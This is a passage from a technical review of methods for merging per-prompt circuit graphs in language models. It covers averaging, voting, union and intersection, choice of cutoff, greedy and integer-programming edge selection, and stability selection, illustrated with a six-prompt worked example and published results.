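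Ranks remove the scale entirely. Wu and colleagues rank each prompt's edges by the size of their scores to plot how similar the prompts are. Averaging such ranks would be another way to combine graphs. In the example, with ties sharing a rank, *a* has an average rank of 1.5, *b* has 2.2, and *e* comes last at 4.75. The drawback is that ranking treats the gap between 3.0 and 0.8 the same as the gap between 0.9 and 0.8.

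The pruning studies also rescale their scores, but across layers instead of prompts. Molchanov and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, because raw scores varied in scale with depth. Michel and colleagues do the same. This makes scores comparable across layers. Edge scores usually shouldn't be rescaled this way, because they already share a unit, the change in logit difference. If every edge in a layer has a small effect, dividing by the layer's norm would still bring the strongest of them into the graph.

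## Union, intersection and voting over pruned graphs

Once a researcher has pruned each prompt's graph, all that remains of an edge is its selection frequency, the share of pruned graphs that contain it. The combined graph keeps every edge whose selection frequency is at least *P*, the consensus cutoff, so union, vote and intersection are one rule with different values of *P*. In the six-prompt example, *a* and *b* have a frequency of 6/6, *c* and *d* of 3/6, *e* of 1/6 and *f* of 0, which gives:

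| Rule | Consensus cutoff *P* | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 1/6 | *a, b, c, d, e* |
| Vote | 50% | *a, b, c, d* |
| Intersection | 100% | *a, b* |

Raising *P* can only remove edges, so the voted graph always contains the intersection and lies within the union. The exact wording of the threshold can change the result, since requiring *more* than half of the graphs, instead of at least half, drops both *c* and *d* and returns the intersection.

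Edge *b* survives every version because frequency ignores sign. Counting helpful and harmful appearances separately would give *b* a frequency of 3/6 for each and remove it at any cutoff above 50%. Edge *f* has a frequency of 0, but lowering *τ* from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise it to 100%.

An edge's frequency also depends on the scores of other edges if each graph keeps a fixed number of edges instead of all edges above a score cutoff. Suppose each graph keeps its three strongest edges. On prompt 6, the unusually strong *e* displaces *d*, whose frequency falls to 2/6. Edge *d* then fails a 50% vote, although none of its scores changed. If each graph keeps *m* edges, the frequencies of all edges add up to *m*, so at most *m*/*P* edges can reach the voting cutoff *P*.

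### How the number of prompts changes the result

As a researcher adds prompts, the union can only grow and the intersection can only shrink. After the first three prompts in the example, both are {*a*, *b*, *c*}, which looks like perfect agreement. Prompt 4 then adds *d* to the union and removes *c* from the intersection, and prompt 6 adds *e* to the union.

Chance alone would drive the two apart. Suppose each prompt's graph includes a certain edge with probability *q*, independently of the other prompts. The edge enters the union of *n* graphs with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* and survives their intersection with probability *q*^*n*. For a vote, the probability comes from the binomial distribution:

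| Prompts | Edge in 1% of graphs enters the union | Edge in 90% of graphs survives the intersection | Edge in 60% of graphs passes a 50% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 53% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.003% | 98% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | effectively 0 | over 99.9% |

If pruning kept each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges by accident in 1% of graphs, a single graph would contain about 325 accidental edges, but the union of 100 graphs would contain about 20,600. The intersection instead leaves out edges that matter, because an edge that matters on nine prompts out of ten has almost no chance of appearing in all 100 graphs. The union keeps growing and the intersection keeps shrinking as prompts are added, so a union over 100 prompts is not comparable with a union over 1,000.

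The result of a vote stabilizes as prompts are added, because it depends on the share of graphs that contain an edge rather than on any single graph. If an edge appears in a fraction *q* of graphs, its frequency measured over *n* prompts has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). For an edge in half the graphs, that is 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.6 with 1,000. Only edges whose frequency is close to the cutoff remain uncertain.

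A single prompt's graph can be quite noisy. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, used EAP-IG to find 1,000-edge circuits for IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Circuits found from one prompt recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on that prompt, while the circuit found from averaged scores recovered about 65% of its performance on the dataset. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the first is an average over prompts and the second is measured on the whole dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the difference to noisy gradients and to scoring each edge alone, which ignores how edges combine. Averaging over a dataset lowers the score of an edge that scores highly only occasionally.

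Voting also filters out such edges if the errors differ from prompt to prompt, whereas a union keeps them all. But if the scoring method makes the same mistake on every prompt, as edge attribution patching did with the first MLP block on subject–verb agreement, every graph will contain the mistake, so no value of *P* will remove it. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a rewording of a prompt could be faithful to the original even when the prompt's own circuit was not, so they sample several candidate circuits and look for the best one instead of merging them.

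### Real selection frequencies

Measured edge frequencies differ greatly from those of edges drawn at random. Méloux and colleagues computed 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, varying several search settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of those, 231 appeared in at least 10% of circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and 7 in more than 80%. The union is therefore about 66 times as large as the set of edges found in more than 80% of circuits.

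The frequencies add up to the average circuit size, so these counts imply an average of between about 45 and 141 edges. Even at 45 edges, 330 circuits drawn at random would have covered about 12,000 edges instead of 464. The search repeatedly selects edges from the same small part of the model, but rarely exactly the same edges. These circuits differ in settings as well as data, so the counts don't directly measure how graphs vary between prompts.

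Edges differ in frequency, and they also tend to appear in the same graphs. Whether *c* appears depends on the template, so the six prompts amount to only two independent draws for *c*. Adding a hundred more prompts from template A would leave *c* in an intersection over template A, but adding a single prompt from template B would remove it. Formulas that assume independent prompts would be wrong in both cases.

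Franco and colleagues found this kind of clustering in real graphs when they traced IOI prompts in two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the graphs split cleanly into one cluster for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed more, smaller clusters that followed the wording. A sample of prompts with a single name order would therefore miss one of the two clusters in GPT-2 small, and a sample with a single wording would miss most of the clusters in Pythia-160M.

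Addition has a similar structure in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. He scored the model's edges on each subtask and compared the rankings without thresholding the scores. Linking subtasks with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, such as sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family. This evidence suggests that the subtasks have both shared structure and real differences, and that which of these a study reports depends on the correlation threshold it uses.

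A researcher therefore has to measure how the union and intersection change with the number of prompts. Adding the prompts in several random orders and plotting the sizes of both sets would show whether either has levelled off. Sampling the prompts template by template would show whether a set levelled off only because the sample lacked variety.

### Alternatives that never operate together

The union of the example is {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*}, which is not the graph of any prompt. It includes both edges for detecting the repeated name, *c* and *d*, although the model uses only one of them on each prompt. The 50% vote has the same problem. A vote can produce a graph that no prompt has even when every edge in it has a clear majority. If three prompts have the graphs {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}, each edge appears in two of the three, so the vote returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

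In GPT-2 small, a single head can receive alternative inputs of this kind. Franco and colleagues labeled the signal each edge carries and compared the signals reaching head 9.9, one of the heads that copy out the name. In template B, the correct name, "Mary", comes after "John" in the opening pair. Four earlier heads mark the later name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. In template A, the correct name comes first, so this mark can't identify it, and the head uses more general cues about repeated structure. The two sets of incoming signals had a negative cosine similarity. A union over both orders would give head 9.9 both sets of inputs, as if both drove its attention in every sentence.

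Selection frequencies can't show this, because two edges that each appear in half of the graphs may always appear together or never. Counting how often each *pair* of edges appears in the same graph would distinguish the cases. The count is six for *a* and *b* and zero for *c* and *d*. The 464 edges of the Greater-Than circuits form about 107,000 pairs, which are trivial to count.

Franco and colleagues avoid the problem by not merging graphs. They describe each cluster by a representative circuit, the graph with the smallest average distance from the others in the cluster. This is at least a graph that the method found on a real prompt. However, it works best within a cluster. Over all six prompts of the example, the representative graph by Jaccard distance is {*a*, *b*, *c*}, with an average distance of 0.32 against 0.35 for {*a*, *b*, *d*}, and it omits *d*, which half of the prompts use.

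### Missing routes in the intersection

The intersection {*a*, *b*} has no edge for detecting the repeated name. Every prompt's graph contains such an edge, but it differs between the two templates, so neither version is in the intersection. The intersection therefore shows how the model outputs a name but not how it rules out the other one.

The surviving edges may not form a path from input to output. Suppose *c* and *d* run from different earlier heads into the same later head, *a* runs from that later head to the output, and *b* belongs to another route. The intersection keeps *a* but drops every edge that leads into it. If the researcher then deletes nodes with no incoming edges, as Hanna and colleagues do, *a* disappears too, although it is the most consistent edge in the table. Cleaning up each prompt's graph beforehand doesn't prevent this, because all six graphs were already connected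 before the intersection.

A union keeps every path in the per-prompt graphs because it contains each graph whole, but a vote breaks any path with a link that appears in too few graphs to meet the cutoff. For every value of *P* above the union's, it is therefore worth checking that the combined graph still connects the input to the output.

Voting on nodes avoids this break. The later head appears in all six graphs, so it passes any vote on nodes, even though each of its two inputs appears in only three. But the vote no longer records which inputs the head used.

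### When a union performs worse than its parts

A union can perform worse than one of the prompt graphs it includes. Adding a component to a circuit restores that component's contribution from the full model, which can counteract the rest of the circuit.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested unions of circuits for different tasks. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten operations for editing strings of symbols, such as *reverse*, which outputs a string backwards, *repeat*, which outputs it twice, and *echo*, which outputs it once and then repeats the last symbol. For each operation, they trained a mask over the model's neurons, similar to the masks of Edge Pruning, on 16,000 examples. Neurons outside a circuit received their average activation over the task's data. The researchers then took the union of two masks and measured how often it produced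 the correct output:

| Task tested | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| *copy* | *repeat*: 90% | *reverse*: 0% | 80% |
| *reverse* | *swap*: 27% | *reverse*: 96% | 45% |

The *swap* operation exchanges the first and last symbols. The union of the *swap* and *reverse* circuits contains every neuron of the *reverse* circuit but reverses strings correctly less than half as often as the *reverse* circuit alone. Some unions also gained abilities. Neither the *repeat* nor the *reverse* circuit could perform *echo*, but their union did so 78% of the time. Similarly, the union of the *swap* and *reverse* circuits reached 33% on *shift*, which moves the first symbol to the end.

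Mondorf and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because adding a second circuit moves the model's activations toward those of a different task. Some of the loss could also come from the values used to replace neurons outside the union. The researchers used averages from the first circuit's task, so the result depends on which circuit comes first.

Each of these circuits is for a whole task rather than a single prompt, and the model is small and specialized. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.20 to 0.30, so a union added many new neurons. Graphs from two prompts of one task will often overlap more, so their union may harm faithfulness less. But the experiment shows that a union can be less faithful than the circuits it combines, so a combined graph of *c* and *d* needs its own faithfulness test on both templates, even if all six original graphs passed theirs.

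### How much recurs across 1,000 prompts

Li and Subramani ran the largest study of voting across prompts. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a science exam benchmark. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between two and four billion parameters each. For each task and model, they computed graphs for 1,000 prompts. In their main results, they kept the top 10% of nodes in each graph.

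They did this at two levels of detail. In the component-level graphs, the possible nodes are the model's 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, depending on the model. In the neuron-level graphs, they are the roughly 229,000 to 350,000 single neurons inside the MLP blocks. The scores came from EAP-IG and from relevance patching (RelP), a similar method that multiplies the change in a node's activation by a modified gradient.

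Li and Subramani measure agreement by reuse, the average share of a prompt's graph that the combined graph covers. With *Gᵢ* for the pruned graph of prompt *i* and *S* for the combined graph at cutoff *P*,

reuse = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*S* ∩ *Gᵢ*| / |*Gᵢ*|

In the worked example, edge reuse is 96% at a cutoff of 50% and 64% at a cutoff of 100%. Reuse for a union is always 100%, however little the prompts share, so a reuse figure means little without its cutoff. When every graph has the same number of nodes, reuse at a cutoff of 100% is the number of nodes in the intersection divided by the number in one graph.

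For heads and MLP blocks under EAP-IG, median reuse over models and tasks was 88.6% at a cutoff of 50%. Mean reuse fell to 60.8% at 85% and to 38.5% at 100%, so more than a third of a typical graph appeared in all 1,000 graphs. A node with an independent 99% chance of appearing in each graph would appear in all 1,000 only 0.004% of the time, so the nodes in the intersection must almost always be among the strongest 10%.

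Reuse was much lower for single neurons, with a median of 3.9% at a cutoff of 50%, below 2% at 75% and effectively zero by 85%. Random selection would have given even less, since a neuron with a 10% chance of appearing in each graph would practically never appear in half of 1,000 graphs. Reuse also varied widely between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's graph had about 24,000 neurons, and a 50% vote under EAP-IG kept 173 neurons for ARC Challenge and about 6,900 for the questions about colours.

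The votes are on nodes, so the component-level figures don't directly measure edge reuse. The combined graph includes the model's connections between the surviving nodes, whether or not those connections mattered on any prompt. A head can recur while its inputs change, as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small does, so edge reuse could be well below 88.6%.

High reuse also depends on the scoring method. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 at the component level, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A node's presence in every graph may therefore reflect the method's bias as well as the model's behaviour.

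### Whether recurring nodes matter for the task

A node can recur without affecting the answer, so Li and Subramani tested the combined graphs by ablation. They set every node kept by a 50% vote to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They then did the same with a random set of nodes from outside the graph, matched for number and type. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses without the voted nodes than without the random ones, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

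They also measured whether the nodes were specific to their task. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the researcher removes its own nodes, minus the average accuracy it loses when the researcher removes the nodes of each of the other five tasks. The main results were:

| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
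| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The RelP components recurred almost as often as the EAP-IG components, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones, so recurrence is poor evidence of importance. The results also varied by task. Necessity was low at both levels for true-or-false logic, a task on which some models were not far above chance to begin with.

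The necessity of 0.56 for EAP-IG components needs some caution, because a matched control set was often impossible. In Gemma 2 2B, the voted graph for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for a control set. The comparison may therefore partly measure the damage from losing nearly all the MLP blocks. Neurons are numerous enough for a proper match, so their necessity of about 0.5 is more reliable.

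The specificity gap of 0.7 points means that removing a task's own components hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's components. The components that recur across one task's prompts seem to be mostly the ones that recur across the prompts of all the tasks. The 5.4-point gap under RelP came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP.

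The small gap under EAP-IG is partly due to overlap between the graphs. For the Gemma models, the voted graphs for IOI and true-or-false logic were identical, so removing either one does the same damage. A model that loses most of its MLP blocks will also probably fail at any task, which makes smaller differences between the graphs hard to detect. The test is therefore better evidence that component-level votes fail to isolate a task's mechanism than that the model has no such mechanism.

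Li and Subramani intersected the six voted graphs for Llama-3.2-3B to find the components that the tasks share. The intersection contained 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One head directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern known as an attention sink. Another attended to the tokens each task depended on, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. Li and Subramani regard this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery, but they did not analyse the MLP blocks.

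For each pair of tasks, the researchers separated the components that the two intersections shared from those found in only one. Removing the shared components did the most damage for most tasks, but addition was an exception. The components found in addition's intersection but not the other task's accounted for 95% of addition accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy on the other tasks by 25%. A component-level vote can therefore contain a mechanism specific to one task, but finding it requires subtracting the components that votes on other tasks also select.

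Changes during training also suggest that recurrence is not a sign of a learned skill. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model with checkpoints saved throughout training, reuse at a 95% cutoff was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, before the model could do addition or the multiple-choice tasks. Reuse in that period was 44% to 67%, depending on the task. It then declined, although accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was near chance for most of that time.

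Neurons recur far less, but those that do are more specific to their task. Removing a task's voted neurons lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points more than removing another task's did. IOI was again an exception, since removing its voted neurons left accuracy unchanged. An experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B points to a reason. Removing the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the IOI graphs left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing the top 10% of features on each prompt separately lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000.

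Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Voting therefore discarded the features that determined the answer. Using more prompts would not help. If a feature is active only for the name "Mary" and "Mary" is the answer to 5% of the prompts, the feature's selection frequency will stay near 5%, however essential it is on those prompts.

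## Setting the cutoff

A researcher who averages edge scores has to decide how large an average must be to keep an edge, while one who uses voting has to decide which edges belong in each prompt's graph before counting them. The six-prompt example has mostly used a cutoff of 0.5, but other values and other kinds of cutoff produce different graphs from the same scores.

### Four kinds of cutoff

Researchers can keep all edges above a fixed score, a fixed number of edges, or the strongest edges that make up a given share of the total score. They can also keep adding edges until the graph reaches a target faithfulness. The signed means in the example are 0.85 for *a*, 0.5 for *e*, 0.4 for *c*, 0.35 for *d*, 0.3 for *f* and 0 for *b*, which add up to 2.4:

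| Kind of cutoff | Setting | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | 0.5 | *a, e* |
| Fixed number | 3 edges | *a, c, e* |
| Share of the total | 80% | *a, c, d, e* |
| Target faithfulness | 85% | *a, c, d, e* |

The last row assumes that these six edges account for the whole difference between clean and corrupted prompts and that their effects are additive. A graph's faithfulness is then its share of the total effect, here 2.1/2.4, or 87.5%. In a real model the effects interact, so researchers have to run each candidate graph to measure its faithfulness.

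The meaning of a fixed score cutoff depends on the task's metric. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean IOI prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so an edge that scores 0.5 accounts for about an eighth of the gap. For subject–verb agreement they used a difference in probabilities, which was 0.16 on clean prompts and −0.16 on corrupted ones, so a cutoff of 0.5 would exceed the entire gap of 0.32.

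A fixed number of edges has no units and makes circuits easy to compare, but tasks differ in how many edges they need. A cutoff set as a share of the total contribution adapts to this, though the result depends on which total the researcher uses. In Oskin's experiment, covering 90% of the sum of absolute contributions took hundreds of times as many components as covering 90% of the net total.

Hanna and colleagues set a target faithfulness of 85% to compare tasks. They tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if necessary, and took the smallest that reached the target. This ties the cutoff to the model's behaviour, but the circuits differ in size, which affects the comparison. The circuit for naming an object's category was much larger than the others and had a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming a capital's country. The circuit for naming a capital's country had a faithfulness of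 0.2 on naming an object's category.

A target for average faithfulness can also hide large errors on single prompts. Under the same assumptions as in the table, {*a*, *c*, *d*, *e*} has a faithfulness of 61% on prompt 1 and 150% on prompt 4, because it lacks *b*, which helps on prompt 1 and hurts on prompt 4.

### Cutting each prompt's scores or the combined scores

If an edge is active on only some prompts, a cutoff is stricter when applied to its mean score than to its score on each prompt. An edge that scores *v* on a share *q* of the prompts and zero elsewhere has a mean of *qv*, so it passes a cutoff of *τ* only if *v* is at least *τ*/*q*. With *τ* at 0.5, an edge like *c*, active on half the prompts, would need a score of 1.0 on each of them, and an edge active on a tenth would need 5.0. If the researcher applies the cutoff to each prompt separately, either edge needs a score of only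 0.5 to enter a prompt's graph.

The opposite happens with noise. Suppose an edge has no effect, but its estimated scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. It passes a cutoff of 0.5 on about 32% of single prompts. Its mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, so it almost never passes. A cutoff of 0.2 on the mean would still exclude this edge while keeping *f*, which contributes 0.3 on every prompt. The same cutoff on single prompts would admit the noisy edge 69% of the time.

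The kind of cutoff matters more when the researcher applies it prompt by prompt. A fixed score cutoff keeps more edges for prompts on which the model is confident, because all the scores tend to be larger on those prompts. A cutoff based on a share of the total corrects for this, but it lets one strong edge crowd out others, as does keeping a fixed number of edges. If each graph in the example keeps the strongest edges that cover 80% of the summed sizes, the graph for prompt 6 keeps *e*, *a* and *b* but loses *d*. Raising the share to 85% brings *d* back, and all six graphs are then the same as with a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

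Direct comparisons of per-prompt and combined cutoffs on a real model seem to be lacking.

### Greedy selection

Keeping the top *n* edges often leaves dead ends, nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edge, which the researcher then has to delete. Hanna and colleagues avoid half of the problem with a greedy search that builds the graph backward from the output:

1. Start with the output as the only node.
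2. Find all edges that lead into a node already in the graph, and add the one with the largest absolute score. Add the node it comes from as well.
3. Repeat until the graph has *n* edges.
4. Delete nodes with no incoming edges, and repeat until none remain.

Every edge the search adds has a route to the output, but it may not have one from the input. A search that started from the input could add edges with no route to the output. Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top *n* edges. They suspect that finding the best connected graph exactly is computationally intractable for large models.

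To see what greedy search can miss, suppose that *c* and *d* run from the input into one head, and *a* runs from that head to the output. Edge *e* runs from the input into another head, and *f* runs from there to the output. With a budget of four edges and the signed means as scores, leaving *b* aside:

| Method | Edges chosen | Left after deleting dead ends | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four | *a, c, d, e* | *a, c, d* | 1.6 |
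| Greedy | *a, c, d, f* | *a, c, d* | 1.6 |
| Best connected graph | *a, c, e, f* | *a, c, e, f* | 2.05 |

Greedy search finds *e* only after adding *f*, the weakest of the five edges, and by then it has used up the budget.

Because of this last step, the final graph can be smaller than the budget. On subject–verb agreement, with a budget of 1,000 edges, the final graph had 807 edges for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG, and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence.

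### Ranking by size or by signed value

Ranking edges by size brings in those that work against the right answer. Suppose the example had one more edge, *g*, that scored −0.8 on every prompt. The total effect would fall from 2.4 to 1.6. If effects add up and *b* stays out, faithfulness changes with the number of edges like this:

| Edges kept | Ranked by size | Ranked by signed value |
|---|---|---|
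| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 3% | 84% |
| 3 | 34% | 109% |
| 4 | 59% | 131% |
| 5 | 81% | 150% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Ranking by size adds *g* second, before most of the edges it normally counteracts, and the circuit almost stops working. Ranking by signed value adds *g* last, so the circuit outperforms the full model from three edges onward.

Mueller and colleagues argue that both aims are legitimate, and their MIB benchmark has a score for each. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, is higher for circuits that perform well. The circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between that curve and 1, is lowest for circuits that match the full model. Mueller and colleagues approximate both scores from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%, so comparisons between methods don't depend on a single cutoff. But 80% of the range lies above a circuit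 size of 20%, so the small circuits that people try to read hardly affect either score.

The benchmark's code ranks edges by signed value for CPR and by absolute value for CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods that correctly identify harmful edges, because they include those edges early. The example supports this, since faithfulness differs from 1 by an average of 0.45 over the six circuit sizes when edges are ranked by absolute value, and by 0.26 when they are ranked by signed value. However, the poor score comes partly from the order in which edges are added, and leaving out *g* also distorts the circuit, as the 150% shows.

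### Stable signs, positive edges and integer programming

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how they selected edges. They first computed the scores on 10 samples of the data. The score's sign changed between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They left out edges whose average score was practically zero.

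The samples appear to be subsets of the data, so each score is already an average, and more edges would probably change sign between individual prompts. If the samples were independent, an edge with no average effect would change sign at least once in 99.8% of cases, and an edge whose true average was two standard errors from zero would do so in about a fifth. A change of sign therefore mostly identifies edges whose average is small compared with its noise, though it could also identify an edge like *b*.

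Nikankin and colleagues then tested three changes to edge selection:

- **Bootstrap filter.** They drew 10 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement and scored every edge on each. They kept an edge if the interval *μ* ± 1.96 *σ*/√10 lay entirely beyond a significance threshold on one side of zero, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its 10 scores.
- **Positive-edge quota.** They reserved a set share of the budget for the edges with the highest positive scores, and filled the rest by size. With a share of 0.6 and a budget of ten, at least six edges are positive.
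- **Integer programming.** Instead of searching greedily, they used a solver to find the set of edges with the highest total score within the budget. Every node in use, apart from the input and output, must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge. Since the graph has no cycles, this puts every chosen edge on a path from input to output.

The bootstrap filter is more lenient than its 95% interval suggests. The spread of bootstrap averages already estimates how much the average would vary between datasets, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow to reflect that variation. With a significance threshold of zero, more than half of the edges with no true effect would pass the filter.

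For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues chose integer programming with the quota, and for CPR, integer programming with the filter. These are the results on the public test sets, against greedy selection:

| Task and model | CMD: greedy | CMD: new | CPR: greedy | CPR: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.490 | 2.506 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.266 | 2.509 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.616 | 5.452 |
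| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.061 | 1.093 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.877 | 1.915 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma 2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.910 | 1.892 |

Each combination beat greedy selection in four of six cases. The largest gain was 11% in CPR, for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. The gains in CMD were all under 5%, and the largest change there was a loss of about 15%.

In validation tests of each change alone, the filter improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, it raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. These results mostly conflict with the suggestion by Arad and colleagues, who organized the competition, that removing edges with inconsistent effects may make the circuit behave more like the full model. One possible reason is that the filter also discards edges with real effects, like *b*, leaving too few to reproduce the model.

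The quota needed tuning for each model and task. With integer programming, quotas of 0.6 or more gave the best CMD in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, while lower quotas were better for Gemma 2 on IOI and multiple choice. Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but they were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't match the edges' true importance well enough for an optimal selection to improve faithfulness much. The solver also becomes too slow as the number of edges grows, which limited their tests to the smaller models.

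### Voting over pruning settings

Researchers can also combine scores across methods instead of prompts. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid ensemble that averages the scores from several methods. They also tried the maximum, which works like a union of the methods' circuits, and the minimum, which works like an intersection, but the mean gave the best results.

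For a single prompt, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) computes one feature-level graph and prunes it several times with Ameisen and colleagues' influence method, using a different pair of node and edge cutoffs each time. An edge's stability is the share of settings under which it survives, and the consensus circuit contains the edges that survive under all of them. A stable edge doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of cutoffs for that prompt, but it may be missing from another prompt's graph.

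This vote adds nothing if the settings produce nested graphs, meaning that each graph contains all the edges of every stricter one. For prompt 4 of the example, cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 give the graphs {*a*, *b*, *d*, *f*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} and {*a*, *b*}. Their intersection is {*a*, *b*}, the graph from the strictest cutoff, and their union is the graph from the loosest. Any vote in between also returns one of the three graphs.

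Parekh therefore combines settings that are strict on nodes and loose on edges with settings that are the reverse. A cutoff of 60% for nodes and 99% for edges keeps few nodes but most of the connections between them, while 90% for nodes and 95% for edges keeps more nodes but removes more of their connections. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus of three nested settings matched a single setting on all 50 prompts, while the consensus of nine settings that were not nested did so on only 8.

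Parekh reports that the consensus circuit is about 40 times smaller than the union of all settings. This ratio matches the edge counts from the three nested settings, where 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, survived in every setting. By his own argument, that consensus is the strictest setting and the union is the loosest, so the ratio compares two cutoffs and doesn't measure any benefit from voting.

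He also tested the consensus by patching on 20 prompts. He took activations from a prompt with a different answer, inserted them at the consensus nodes, and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for randomly chosen nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Patching every node in the union gave 34.2, so the consensus nodes reached 57% of this ceiling. An appendix table for the three nested settings lists the same 17.8 gap between consensus and matched nodes, which suggests that this test also used the strictest setting.

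The comparisons with non-nested settings are mixed. The consensus retained more of the graph's total edge weight than an equal number of random edges from the union on 37 of 50 prompts with nine settings, but on only 20 with five. The best single setting for each prompt did better than the consensus on 44 of 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and 14 of 20 in Llama 3.2 1B. A researcher can identify that setting only after comparing the results, so the consensus may still be a reasonable choice when the best setting is unknown. *CIRCUS* is a single-author preprint, and its prompts are short factual completions, such as capitals and arithmetic.

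### A bound on false selections

Parekh adapted his method from a statistical technique that comes with a guarantee. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw a random half of the data, run a selection method on it, and repeat this with new halves, about 100 times. They keep the variables selected in at least a share *π* of the runs. If there are *p* variables and each run selects *q* of them on average, then, under certain assumptions:

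expected number of false selections ≤ *q*² / ((2*π* − 1) *p*)

If a model has 30,000 edges, each half-sample selects 400 of them, and the cutoff *π* is 0.9, the bound is 160,000 / (0.8 × 30,000), or about 6.7. Lowering *π* to 0.6 raises the bound to 26.7. With *π* at 0.9, each half-sample could select only about 155 edges if the bound were to be 1.

The derivation uses pairs of halves that share no data. If all irrelevant edges are equally likely to be selected, each has a chance of at most *q*/*p* of being selected in one half, and at most (*q*/*p*)² in both. An edge selected in 90% of halves is missing from each half of a random pair 10% of the time, so it is in both at least 80% of the time, which is 2*π* − 1 for *π* = 0.9. Dividing (*q*/*p*)² by 2*π* − 1 therefore gives an upper limit on the chance that an irrelevant edge is selected in at least a fraction *π* of halves. Multiplying by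 the number of edges gives the bound. At *π* = 0.5 the divisor is zero, so the bound doesn't apply to a 50% vote.

The proof assumes that:

- the observations are independent and come from the same distribution;
- the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, so swapping any of them would leave the selection probabilities unchanged;
- the selection method is no worse than random guessing.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard the last assumption as harmless but concede that exchangeability is stronger than one would wish. They report that the bound held well on real data. In one test they shuffled measurements of 160 genes so that no true connections remained among 12,720 possible edges. With the bound set at 30, the method selected very few edges or none. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) likewise describes exchangeability as restrictive but apparently far from necessary. *Stability Selection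 for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice and says the bound is likely to be less reliable when the selection method treats some variables as groups.

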